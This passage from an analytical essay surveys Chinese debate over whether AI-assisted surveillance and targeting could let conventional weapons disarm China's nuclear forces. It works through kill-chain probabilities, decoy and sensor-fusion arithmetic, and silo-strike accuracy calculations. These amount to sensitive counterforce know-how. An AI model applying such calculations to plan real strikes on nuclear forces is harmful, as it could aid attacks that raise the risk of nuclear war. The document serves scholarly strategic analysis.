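# AI-enabled conventional strike and the survivability of China's nuclear forces: the Chinese debate

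## What does it mean for China's nuclear forces to survive an attack?

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and promised at the same time never to use nuclear weapons first. It plans to deter a nuclear attack by being able to absorb one and strike back with the weapons that remain, so deterrence depends on how many would remain. A nuclear force's survivability is the share of it that would still be usable after an enemy attack.

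For most of the nuclear age, Chinese planners feared a nuclear attack. Since the 1990s, Chinese military and academic writers have also worried about precise non-nuclear weapons. More recently, they have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help an attacker find and destroy so many Chinese missiles with such weapons that retaliation would fail.

### The force in 2026

China publishes no count of its warheads, so every figure is an outside estimate. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from around 600 a year earlier. A July 2026 table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives the same total, but Kristensen and Korda also worked on that table, so the two estimates are not independent. The US Department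 of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

All these numbers are uncertain. Hui Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) gives about 290 warheads for 2019, while the Pentagon's 2020 figure was in the low 200s.

The Bulletin's estimates, added up by the way China bases each weapon, come out as follows.

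| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos (DF-5, DF-31B) | 343 silos | 221 | Hardness, numbers |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks (DF-31A/AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 | Movement, concealment |
| Intermediate-range missiles on trucks (DF-26) | 300 | 100 | Movement, concealment |
| Submarine missiles (JL-3) | 72, on 6 submarines | 72 | Concealment at sea |
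| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 | Leaving base in time |
| Warheads made for launchers still to come | – | 19 | – |
| Total | | 620 | |

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile. It cannot move, and it is hard to keep secret. In 2021, researchers outside government reported finding three new silo fields in the deserts of northern and western China. A list of missile brigades in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives 120 silos at Hami, 110 at Yumen and 90 at Yulin. Silos survive because they are reinforced and numerous, and an attacker has to land a weapon on or very near each one. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, a background paper from a Washington research institute, raises the possibility of a "shell game" in which China leaves some silos empty and the attacker has to guess which ones hold missiles. The brigade list also notes possible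 decoy silos at two of the older DF-5 sites.

It is unclear how many of the new silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team at the Federation of American Scientists had monitored all three fields by commercial satellite and had not found enough evidence to corroborate that, though the Pentagon may be drawing on intercepts or human sources. If outside analysts with regular imagery cannot tell a full silo from an empty one, China has some chance of concealing which silos hold missiles, at least from cameras.

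Silos are vulnerable to nuclear attack. Kristensen and Korda note that one missile with several separately aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so the attacker can use fewer missiles than it destroys. This is one reason China is working on early-warning counterstrike, which means launching after sensors detect an attack but before it lands.

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and it has far less protection than a silo. According to Popular Science's *A snapshot of the world's nuclear weapons*, road-mobile missiles are vulnerable when found but can relocate to avoid a strike. Their brigades are also spread across several sites. The unit at Xiangyang in Hubei province has at least four separate launch sites, and the one at Datong in Qinghai has at least three. China has also dug thousands of underground shelters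 for its nuclear and conventional missiles, according to a Pentagon estimate cited by CSIS. The newer DF-31AG launcher can leave the road more easily than its predecessor. Because these missiles use solid fuel, crews do not have to fuel them before firing. The old liquid-fueled DF-5 was most exposed during fueling.

The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The figure of 100 nuclear warheads assumes that about a third of the 300 launchers have a nuclear mission. An attacker would have to target all 300 to be sure of destroying the nuclear ones. Strikes meant only for the conventional ones, say to protect ships or air bases in a war over Taiwan, might destroy nuclear missiles by accident. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement".

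Missile submarines, nuclear-powered boats that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, rely almost entirely on concealment to survive. China has six, each with 12 missiles. Their older missile, the JL-2, has a range of a little over 7,200 kilometers. That is enough to reach Alaska, Guam or Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). The JL-3, which has replaced it, can reach parts of the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters, so a submarine no longer has to enter the open Pacific to strike them. US officials have said privately that a submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. If so, about a dozen warheads are hidden at sea at most times. The 20 H-6N bombers, the smallest part of the force, survive only if they leave their airfields before the attack arrives.

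Counting launchers does not account for where the warheads are. China may have had up to 34 warheads on or with its operational forces in January 2026, an estimate that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls considerably uncertain. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, keeps the rest in a central underground complex near the city of Baoji and in smaller regional stores. A warhead deep in a tunnel is hard to destroy, but it counts as surviving only if crews can still bring it to a working missile and receive an order to fire. The same force could therefore do badly against a surprise attack but much better against one three weeks into a crisis, after mobile launchers had dispersed with their warheads on board. Survivability estimates are hard to use unless they specify which of these cases they assume.

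### Why a small force has to hide

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, a policy called no first use, and repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The accompanying strategy is assured retaliation, a term Fravel and Medeiros (2010) used in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* for deterring an adversary by threatening unacceptable damage in reply. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, found the same idea throughout the PLA's doctrinal texts, which describe only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack on China. The PLA also planned to retaliate in several waves, so some weapons have to survive well beyond the first exchange.

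Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. They are the natural way to counter a strategy of assured retaliation, because a country that destroys the other side's weapons on the ground has less to fear from retaliation.

Chinese leaders have never thought that deterrence took very many weapons. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, according to Zhang. The trouble with a small stockpile is the survival rate it requires. The number of warheads that reach their targets in a retaliation is roughly

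$$N \times s \times p$$

where *N* is the number China starts with, *s* is the share that survives the attack in usable condition, and *p* is the share of those that then gets past missile defenses.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack destroys nine warheads in ten. The United States, with a stockpile of about 3,700, would have 370 left, which is more than China owned in 2019. China would have 62 left today and would have had 29 left in 2019. In the mid-1990s, only about twenty Chinese missiles, all DF-5s, could reach the continental United States, and two would have survived. If missile defenses then stopped half of the incoming warheads, China would have landed one in the mid-1990s, while the United States would land 185 today.

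Unlike a country with thousands of warheads, China could not let an enemy know where most of its warheads were, and it organized its forces accordingly. Cunningham and Fravel describe a principle that Chinese texts call "close defense", which covers measures to keep the force alive. These measures were at first concealment and later mobility as well. The DF-31, China's first truck-mobile intercontinental missile, entered service in 2006. Before that, China's own leaders were not confident in the strategy, which rested on a few slow-fueling missiles and a first-generation missile submarine so troubled that it never made a deterrent patrol.

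The growth from about 290 warheads to 620 has eased the dependence on hiding without ending it. (Whether survivability is the main reason for that growth is a matter of dispute: Zhang thinks so, while some US officials see a bid for parity with the United States.)

### What "disarming" China would require

Writers on this subject often shift between three claims without saying so: that an attack would destroy some Chinese weapons, that it would leave too few to retaliate, and that an attacker could be confident of this beforehand. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

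Few dispute that China would lose some weapons in an attack. Any serious strike on silos at known coordinates, or on submarines in port, would destroy a number of them. A demonstration that a drone or missile can destroy a mobile launcher shows only that some weapons would be lost. A nuclear force can still deter after heavy losses, and China designed its own on the assumption that it would be hit first.

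Showing that too few would survive requires looking at the whole force at once, because the attacker has to deal with the silos, the trucks, the submarine at sea and the stored warheads more or less together, before the survivors disperse or fire. It also requires specifying how many is too few. The attack has to be nearly perfect if the standard is Mao's four bombs on cities, but a much less perfect attack might be enough if China needs dozens of surviving warheads to get a handful through missile defenses.

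Being confident beforehand that an attack will succeed is harder still, because a leader deciding whether to attack has only a forecast. Some Chinese thinking bases deterrence on this uncertainty. The scholar Wu Riqiang has described China's strategy as "first-strike uncertainty," in which the enemy holds back because it cannot rule out that some Chinese nuclear weapons will survive.

Destroying all 132 of the trucks that carry China's intercontinental missiles would be hard. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each truck, independently of the rest, six or seven would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 900 (0.95^132). At 99 percent, far beyond what any military has achieved against mobile missiles, an average of 1.3 trucks would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would still be only about one in four.

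Real failures would not be independent, though. A decoy that fools one sensor will probably fool others of the same type, and a cloudy week hides many trucks at once. Both destroying every target and failing completely are therefore more likely than the simple formula implies. The attacker cannot learn which to expect by practicing, because only a war would fully test the attack.

A government may also overrate its targeting software and attack China even though China can still retaliate. China would then have kept its second strike, meaning its capacity for nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack, but deterrence would have failed. A cautious Chinese planner will want to act once a disarming attack looks possible, while a cautious attacker will wait until success looks nearly certain. A technology can therefore alarm Beijing while falling well short of making an attack sensible for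 Washington.

### Fears of conventional strike before AI

China began expanding its underground shelters in the mid-1980s. Until the 1991 Gulf War, conventional bombs were poorly suited to destroying hardened or hidden missiles. In that war, the US military showed how accurately it could now deliver conventional explosives, and China sped up its work to reinforce and extend the shelters, according to CSIS.

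Chinese authors next worried about Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a US program to hit distant targets fast with non-nuclear weapons, without depending on forces already in the region. Its intended targets were mobile, fleeting or deeply buried, and Chinese authors saw that this description fit their own missile sites and command posts. Cunningham and Fravel give the best account of how seriously they took the program. They reviewed more than sixty articles in a PLA journal on foreign militaries and interviewed military and civilian experts in Beijing in 2014. They could not interview the missile force's own planners or operators, which leaves a real gap in their evidence.

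Most of the experts did not believe that the program made the United States more able, or more willing, to strike China's nuclear forces. Sun Xiangli, a leading Chinese arms control specialist, reasoned that forces built to withstand a nuclear strike could much more easily withstand a limited conventional one. PLA texts also show that the PLA had already been planning for a surprise conventional attack since at least 2004. The PLA's nuclear planners were more worried, having concluded earlier that prompt conventional strike, combined with missile defenses, could weaken the deterrent in the future.

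A minority of the experts worried instead that a US president who would never order a nuclear strike might be tempted to order a quick conventional one, gambling that China would not respond with nuclear weapons. One expert imagined US leaders authorizing an attack on a mobile missile they had located but could not identify as nuclear or conventional.

Conventional counterforce, an attack on nuclear weapons by non-nuclear means, exploits a gap in China's no-first-use pledge. China would break the pledge if it replied with nuclear weapons, but it could lose its means to retaliate piece by piece if it did not. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative PLA text, warned that a conventional attack on the nuclear force would put China in a passive position and weaken its deterrent. Experts in Beijing told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided how it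 would respond and would not make the decision public. This silence is useful to China because an attacker has to allow for a nuclear reply while the pledge stays formally intact.

By the late 2010s some Chinese writers were treating the danger as a general feature of modern war, well beyond any single US program. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 survey of Chinese writing, describes a 2018 article by Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University. Zhang Yan argued that advances in precision guidance and information networks since the Cold War had made it possible to threaten an adversary's nuclear forces with conventional weapons and long-range precision strike. The Chinese term for conventional weapons of this kind is "non-nuclear strategic weapons". The argument concerns what such weapons can threaten; how many missiles China would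 lose to them is another matter. Another analyst, writing in 2019, put more weight on the improving US ability to detect and track missiles before attacking them. (AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear systems, which Chinese writers also fear, is a separate threat.)

The emphasis on detection matters because difficulty in finding the missiles was the main reason the doubters of 2014 gave for their calm. Several told Cunningham and Fravel that US intelligence could not locate China's mobile and concealed missiles well enough for a disarming strike, and that the speed and accuracy of the weapons mattered little. A faster way of searching satellite images and radar returns might ease that limit in a way that faster missiles would not.

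## How could AI help conventional weapons find and hit nuclear forces on land?

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to destroying it and confirming the result. For a mobile launcher, there are six steps: searching for the launcher, recognizing it among other vehicles, tracking it as it moves, choosing a weapon that can reach it in time, hitting it, and checking the damage.

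The chances of success at each step multiply, so an attacker with an independent 90 percent chance at each of the six steps would destroy, and confirm destroying, only about 53 percent of the launchers (0.9^6). A single weak step also limits the whole attack. If 40 of 100 launchers are in tunnels that sensors can't see into, an attacker with perfect software and missiles can still destroy at most 60. AI helps a lot at some of these steps and hardly at all at others.

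Geist and Lohn (2018) argued early on, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that AI could greatly improve image analysis, the combining of sensor data and the guidance of weapons in their last seconds of flight. An attacker needs all three to find and hit missile trucks, which China and Russia adopted because accurate warheads had made silos vulnerable. Like the worried minority of Chinese experts in 2014, Geist and Lohn thought a conventional threat to these forces especially dangerous because it was more believable than a nuclear one. Their employer, the US research institute RAND, had held three workshops in 2017 at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers looked ahead to 2040. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts now worry that AI-enabled US surveillance could expose China's land-based launch sites to precise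 conventional strikes.

The experts at the workshops disagreed about whether AI could track a rival's launchers. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes realistic enough to get past another. That group thought the side hiding its launchers could keep fooling the trackers.

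In the late 1980s, a US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time was not good enough. In 2018, Geist and Lohn described automatic target recognition and the merging of sensor data as forbiddingly difficult. US forces now do both routinely, though they have not had to do so against China.

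### Searching and recognizing

For years, the US military collected far more images than its analysts could look at. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from its satellites, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Software can review the images first and mark the objects an analyst should check. It can also compare today's image with last month's and flag a fresh track leading to a hillside, or use an intercepted radio signal to suggest where to point a camera next.

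Software can analyze only the images that sensors capture. Cloud and darkness block ordinary cameras. Radar works through both, but a steep valley can hide a truck from a satellite low on the horizon, and neither sensor can detect a truck inside a tunnel.

Coverage also has gaps in time, because a satellite in low orbit is overhead for only a few minutes. The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that robotics and AI could allow real-time tracking of an adversary's nuclear missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that this argument assumes a satellite pass every 24 minutes, along with long-range drones, would be enough to follow crews who are actively hiding and using deception. A truck at 40 km/h covers 16 km between passes. Drones would have to fill the gaps by flying over roads deep inside a country with strong air defenses.

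Recognition poses a different problem because trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 similar trucks, and that a program examining satellite images flags 95 percent of the launchers and 0.5 percent of the other trucks. It would find 95 launchers but also flag about 500 ordinary trucks, so only about one in six flagged vehicles would be a launcher.

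A second sensor eliminates nearly all the false alarms, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the attacker adds a radar exactly as accurate as the camera and counts only the vehicles that both sensors flag, about 90 launchers remain (100 × 0.95 × 0.95), along with two or three ordinary trucks (100,000 × 0.005 × 0.005). Combining sensors, which specialists call "fusion", is therefore probably the most valuable thing AI offers at this stage. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was already feeding 179 data sources into its targeting software in 2024, according to CSIS.

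Requiring both sensors to agree gives the attacker more certainty but loses five launchers that the camera alone had found. If the attacker instead counted anything that either sensor flags, it would find nearly all 100 launchers but would also count about 1,000 ordinary trucks.

Now suppose the defender puts out 200 decoys that look real to both the camera and the radar, so that each sensor flags 95 percent of them too. Both sensors would flag about 180 of the decoys.

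| What the attacker counts | Launchers | Ordinary trucks | Decoys | Chance that a flagged object is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the camera | 95 | 500 | none in use | 16% |
| Flagged by either sensor | almost 100 | 1,000 | none in use | 9% |
| Flagged by both sensors | 90 | 2–3 | none in use | 97% |
| Flagged by both, after the defender adds 200 decoys | 90 | 2–3 | 180 | 33% |

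The second sensor was useful because an ordinary truck that looks like a launcher to a camera rarely looks like one on radar. A good decoy looks like a launcher on both, so the two sensors' errors are no longer independent. The attacker then needs evidence that the decoy lacks, such as engine heat, radio traffic or a record of the vehicle leaving a missile base. Another camera or radar would not provide it. The defender can respond by adding heaters and transmitters, which makes each decoy more expensive.

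A launcher disguised as a freight truck never makes the list if the disguise fools both sensors. Even without decoys or disguises, the attacker in this example misses ten of 100 launchers, and those ten may be enough for retaliation.

An adversary can also attack the recognition software directly. Geist and Lohn describe experiments in which altering an image too slightly for a person to notice made a program misclassify it, and they note that an attacker doesn't need access to the program to do this. This would be harder in war, because a missile crew can change only how its truck looks and behaves, not the pixels of an American satellite image.

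### Tracking and hitting a moving truck

Finding a launcher gives the attacker its position at one moment. If the truck then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction, after 15 minutes it can be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometers. A subsonic cruise missile such as the Tomahawk takes about 68 minutes to fly 1,000 km. By then the truck can be 45 km away, and the area is about 6,450 square kilometers. The area grows with the square of the delay,

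$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

where *v* is the truck's speed and *t* is the time since anyone last saw it.

These circles overstate the attacker's difficulty somewhat, because heavy trucks mostly keep to roads. But a conventional warhead covers so little ground that this hardly matters. If one warhead destroys any truck within 50 meters, covering the 15-minute circle would take at least 40,000 warheads. Even if the truck could take only four roads, the attacker would need about 400 warheads per launcher to cover them.

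Geist and Lohn report results from an earlier RAND model of strikes on mobile launchers. Even with nuclear weapons, covering a single launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles were enough if fired from close by. Conventional weapons became a realistic option only at flight times of a few minutes. In three minutes a missile flying at Tomahawk speed covers about 45 km, so for most Chinese launchers the attacker would have to fire from aircraft or drones already over China. A hypersonic missile that covered 1,000 km in ten minutes would help, but the launcher could still be more than 6 km from where the attacker last saw it.

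However, time in RAND's model is counted from the weapon's last update on the target's position, which the weapon can receive in flight. If a missile launched from 1,000 km away gets an update one minute before impact, it has to search only about 1.4 square kilometers, because the truck can travel no more than about 670 meters in that minute. A small camera or radar in the missile's nose can cover that area, and onboard recognition software can pick out the truck and steer the missile toward it without waiting for an operator.

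For this to work, a sensor has to track the truck for the whole hour, and the radio link to the missile has to keep working while China tries to jam it. If the truck drives into a tunnel after fifty minutes, it will no longer be on the road when the missile arrives.

The most useful sensor for following vehicles is a ground moving target indicator (GMTI), a radar that detects moving objects by the slight change in frequency of the waves they reflect. It covers wide areas in any weather. But a truck appears as little more than a moving dot, which disappears when the truck stops. When several trucks pull into the same depot and leave an hour later, an analyst or software has to work out which dot is which.

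AI can help with this matching. It can also use road maps and past behavior to help predict where a truck will go next. During the Cold War, US planners used patterns in Soviet missile movements to narrow their search. Large language models may help find more of these patterns. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for the US military's Maven AI program, has said they can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and identify patterns across time.

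Prediction works best when an opponent keeps to old habits. Geist and Lohn point out that an adversary can deliberately set false precedents in the data a program learns from. A missile brigade might use one set of roads in every peacetime exercise and keep another for war. There is also no record of how Chinese launchers behave in a nuclear crisis, so the software would have to extrapolate from exercises.

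Autonomous drones offer another way to shorten the delay. A drone that carries both a camera and a warhead can attack seconds after it finds a truck, and AI allows it to search without a constant radio link, which makes jamming less effective. Getting drones into place and keeping them there is harder. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* notes that aircraft and drones can wait over an area for a mobile target only if the attacker controls the air, and that the United States could not count on this in a war with China. AI can also plan cruise missile routes around known radars, but US conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach the silo fields deep inside China, and the military might already have used up many of them in the same war.

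Geist and Lohn reckoned that even if an attacker got its weapons close enough, each opportunity to strike would last only minutes, and the attacker's leaders would feel pressure to act quickly. The weapons would also be conspicuous, and a country that saw them gathering around its borders might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers.

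### Choosing a weapon and checking the damage

Choosing a weapon for each target on the list used to be slow staff work, and the gains from AI are best documented at this step. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Image-recognition programs draw a box around a possible target on the operator's screen. The operator selects it, and the software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says that this previously took eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand.

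In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that ran urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have managed before, according to CSIS. That total includes every kind of target, so it is poor evidence about finding hidden launchers but better evidence about the scale of strikes US forces can plan. Disarming China would mean hitting hundreds of targets at nearly the same time, and the ability to plan 1,000 strikes a day removes one practical obstacle to doing so.

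Faster planning helps most against a moving truck when the weapon is already close. Suppose AI cuts the time between sighting a truck and firing from 30 minutes to five. If the weapon is a drone already overhead, the search area shrinks by a factor of 36. If it is a cruise missile with a 68-minute flight and no updates on the way, the total delay falls only from 98 minutes to 73, and the search area shrinks by less than half.

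After the strike, the attacker has to find out what it destroyed. Once the smoke clears and a sensor passes over, software can compare images from before and after the strike in seconds. But a burning decoy can look much like a burning launcher. In the example with 200 decoys, an attacker that hit everything on its list would see about 270 wrecks, 90 of them launchers. It would know that most of the wrecks were decoys, but not that ten launchers had escaped. Surviving crews could also move or fire while the weapons in each repeat attack were in flight.

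### Silos and tunnels

Silos require none of this searching. If outside researchers could find China's new silo fields, the US military certainly has their coordinates. The attacker's problem is a silo's hardness, meaning how much blast and shock it can withstand.

A conventional weapon has to land much closer to a silo than a nuclear weapon does to destroy it, because the distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows roughly with the cube root of its power. A 475-kiloton nuclear warhead is nearly a million times as powerful as the half-ton of explosive on a typical cruise missile, so the conventional warhead has to land about 100 times closer. If the nuclear warhead would wreck a silo from 300 meters away, the conventional one has to land within three meters, which in practice means hitting the lid.

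Whether that is possible depends on accuracy. The usual measure is the circular error probable, the radius within which half of the weapons land. If *r* is the distance at which a weapon destroys the silo and *c* is the circular error probable, the chance that one weapon succeeds is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(r/c)^2}$$

With *r* at three meters, a weapon with an error of five meters succeeds only 22 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 79 percent at two meters and almost 100 percent at one meter, so small gains in accuracy can make a large difference. AI could improve accuracy by matching what a missile's camera sees against stored images of the silo, which works even when China jams the satellite navigation signal. Geist and Lohn thought more generally that AI might make it easier for precise conventional weapons to destroy hardened silos. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites technical studies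 finding that US cruise missiles, designed to stay accurate under jamming, could be about as lethal to China's silos as nuclear warheads.

Besides accuracy, the attacker needs enough weapons that can reach the silos. China has 343 silos, so aiming two weapons at each would take 686. With an error of two meters, about 15 silos would survive if every weapon arrived, and about 57 would survive if air defenses stopped a quarter of them. The attacker might need fewer weapons if it could work out which silos are empty, and AI might help by detecting patterns in maintenance traffic or guard patrols. The long flight does not reduce accuracy against a target that cannot move, but it gives China more time to notice the attack and respond.

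Mobile launchers have the same weakness while they are in their peacetime garrisons, which are fixed and which CSIS considers highly vulnerable. Underground sites are much better protected, but an attacker may only need to block access to them. CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can do this to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance cannot fire until its crew digs it out. China counters this with many tunnels and entrances, some of which the attacker may not know about.

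### US satellites and targeting software in 2026

The US Air Force used to follow ground vehicles with a radar aircraft called Joint STARS, which had to fly within radar range of its targets. That would have put most of China's interior out of reach in a war. The Air Force has retired the aircraft, and the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy satellite agency, are moving the job into orbit. (Finding submarines takes different sensors.)

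The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) began launching a network of many small satellites in 2024. Nearly 200 were in orbit when the NRO's deputy director called the network a foundation for tracking ground vehicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. In a 2026 launch announcement, the NRO put the number in the hundreds and listed ground moving target indication (GMTI) among the missions the network supports. The sixteenth launch took place on December 5, 2026 (Greenwood 2026, *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat*).

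A satellite system that "supports" ground tracking cannot necessarily follow a missile truck yet. In August 2025 the Space Force clarified a general's remarks on this point. It told Breaking Defense (2025) that the satellites due to launch over the following year could "enable" ground tracking but were not built for it. Officials expected to field the tracking capability in 2027, sooner than they had previously estimated, according to Everstine, in *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027*.

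On July 31, 2026, the U.S. Space Force activated a squadron to manage and deliver the satellites' tracking data (Ayre 2026, *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*). Also in July, the nominee to lead the service called moving-target satellites a top priority for deterrence (Wolfe 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). The Space Force asked for more than $1 billion in research money for the system for fiscal 2026. Congress cut this to $719 million but moved some of the funds into the account for buying equipment, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*. That move suggests the program is advancing beyond research. Separate satellites will track aircraft, and the Space Force expects the first of those constellations by 2028.

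The time between the finished network's observations of a given road in China is not public, but it matters more than the number of satellites. A truck can move about 670 meters unseen in a one-minute gap and 16 km in a 24-minute gap. An NRO official has said that the size of the constellation will depend on how often its targets must be observed, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*.

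Satellites can pass over places that aircraft cannot, but China can attack them too. It reportedly tested a weapon fired from a satellite in late October 2026. When RAND asked participants in its third workshop how they would defeat an AI system that tracked their launchers, they suggested attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. Spreading the work over hundreds of satellites is partly a way to protect against such attacks.

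The targeting software is further along than the satellites. Every US regional command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system for managing strikes. The Pentagon's larger goal is to connect any sensor to any weapon, which updating a missile in flight would require. CSIS judges that it has not yet achieved this. In April 2025 government auditors found duplicated work between the services and restrictive rules on sharing data.

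US officials describe all this as a general way to track targets on land and at sea. But DefenseScoop's *Space Force, IC prep to launch more sats* reports that the ground-tracking satellites will first serve Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China. Chinese planners have to judge the system by what it might do to their launchers. Geist and Lohn thought such a system could be destabilizing even if it did not work, as long as the other side believed it did, and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. Based on its study of Chinese military writing, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised US military leaders to weigh the drawbacks as well as the benefits before building a surveillance system to track Chinese mobile launchers autonomously.

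## Why do some Chinese analysts think AI endangers China's ability to retaliate?

Some Chinese analysts think AI will let the United States find China's hidden missiles. Others say deterrence suffers as soon as the United States begins to doubt that China could retaliate, even if AI cannot find the missiles. Still others worry mainly about how the two governments would behave in a crisis or an arms race. Each argument needs different evidence. Most of these analysts work at civilian universities, but the PLA's official newspaper and researchers at its Academy of Military Science have given similar warnings.

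### Finding the hidden missiles

Huang Zhong, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, makes the boldest claim, arguing in *Intelligent Autonomous Weapon* (2020) that AI makes a country much more likely to lose its whole strategic force, and with it the capacity for large-scale retaliation. For most of the nuclear age, Huang writes, the major powers could count on their strategic weapons surviving an attack because the weapons were numerous, dispersed, well hidden and well protected. AI software can now search data from satellites, drones, radars and the internet much faster than people can, and Huang argues that it can use this data to locate hidden weapons and guide more precise strikes against them.

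Huang claims that too few weapons would survive, but gives too little support for this. Faster searching makes launchers harder to hide, and better guidance makes silos less protective. But an attacker would still have to complete all six steps of the kill chain against each of hundreds of dispersed targets. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of success at each of five steps, but only a 60 percent chance of recognizing a launcher. It would destroy, and confirm destroying, about 47 of China's 132 intercontinental missile trucks. If AI raised the chance of recognition to 95 percent, the number would rise to about 74, but dozens of trucks could still fire.

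Huang's evidence comes from American sources, namely an article by Lieber and Press and two RAND publications from 2018. The evidence is weaker than Huang's conclusion suggests, because the experts at RAND's workshops disagreed about whether AI could track launchers at all, and Lieber and Press assumed that crews could not hide between satellite passes. Such borrowing is common. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that Western writing informs Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons. When a Chinese article and an American one agree that launchers are becoming easier to find, they may be relying on the same evidence.

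Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University point to US projects. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), they cite a University of Missouri team that trained software to find suspected Chinese air-defense missile sites in satellite images, and a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon program to find hidden nuclear missiles with AI. They also describe stealth drones dropping sensors, and software combining their readings into a constantly updated picture of mobile missile sites and patrol patterns.

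These examples are good evidence of what the United States wants to do. The Missouri software looked for fixed sites, which is much easier than following a truck. Ground sensors would be a bigger problem for China because they could work under cloud and between satellite passes. However, Ding and Jiang take their account of these sensors from a 2015 article that predates Project Maven, and they do not estimate how many Chinese launchers such a system could follow.

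Chinese technical writers also expect AI to help with prediction. Su and Yuan's annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), includes their translation of a passage on how countries might combine AI with nuclear weapons. One use is comparing intelligence from many sources to predict where an enemy may deploy its nuclear weapons. With a good prediction, an attacker would know which valleys to watch, but it would still need a sensor to find the missile truck there and would have to check the truck's location again shortly before the weapon arrived.

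In Huang's account, the attack could be nuclear. Huang argues that a country that leads in AI becomes more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons, or to threaten to use them, because its opponent may no longer be able to retaliate in kind. The leading country can then demand concessions without firing anything. Huang also warns that an opponent may mistake preparations to retaliate for preparations to attack. This risk matters particularly for China because its mobile launchers are safest after they leave their garrisons. If dozens of them drove out with warheads on board during a crisis, American analysts might expect a Chinese first strike.

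### Attacking with drone swarms

On July 20, 2021, an opinion article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, warned about drone swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. According to China Brief, the article said that swarms could get through several layers of air defenses and strike first, threatening China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

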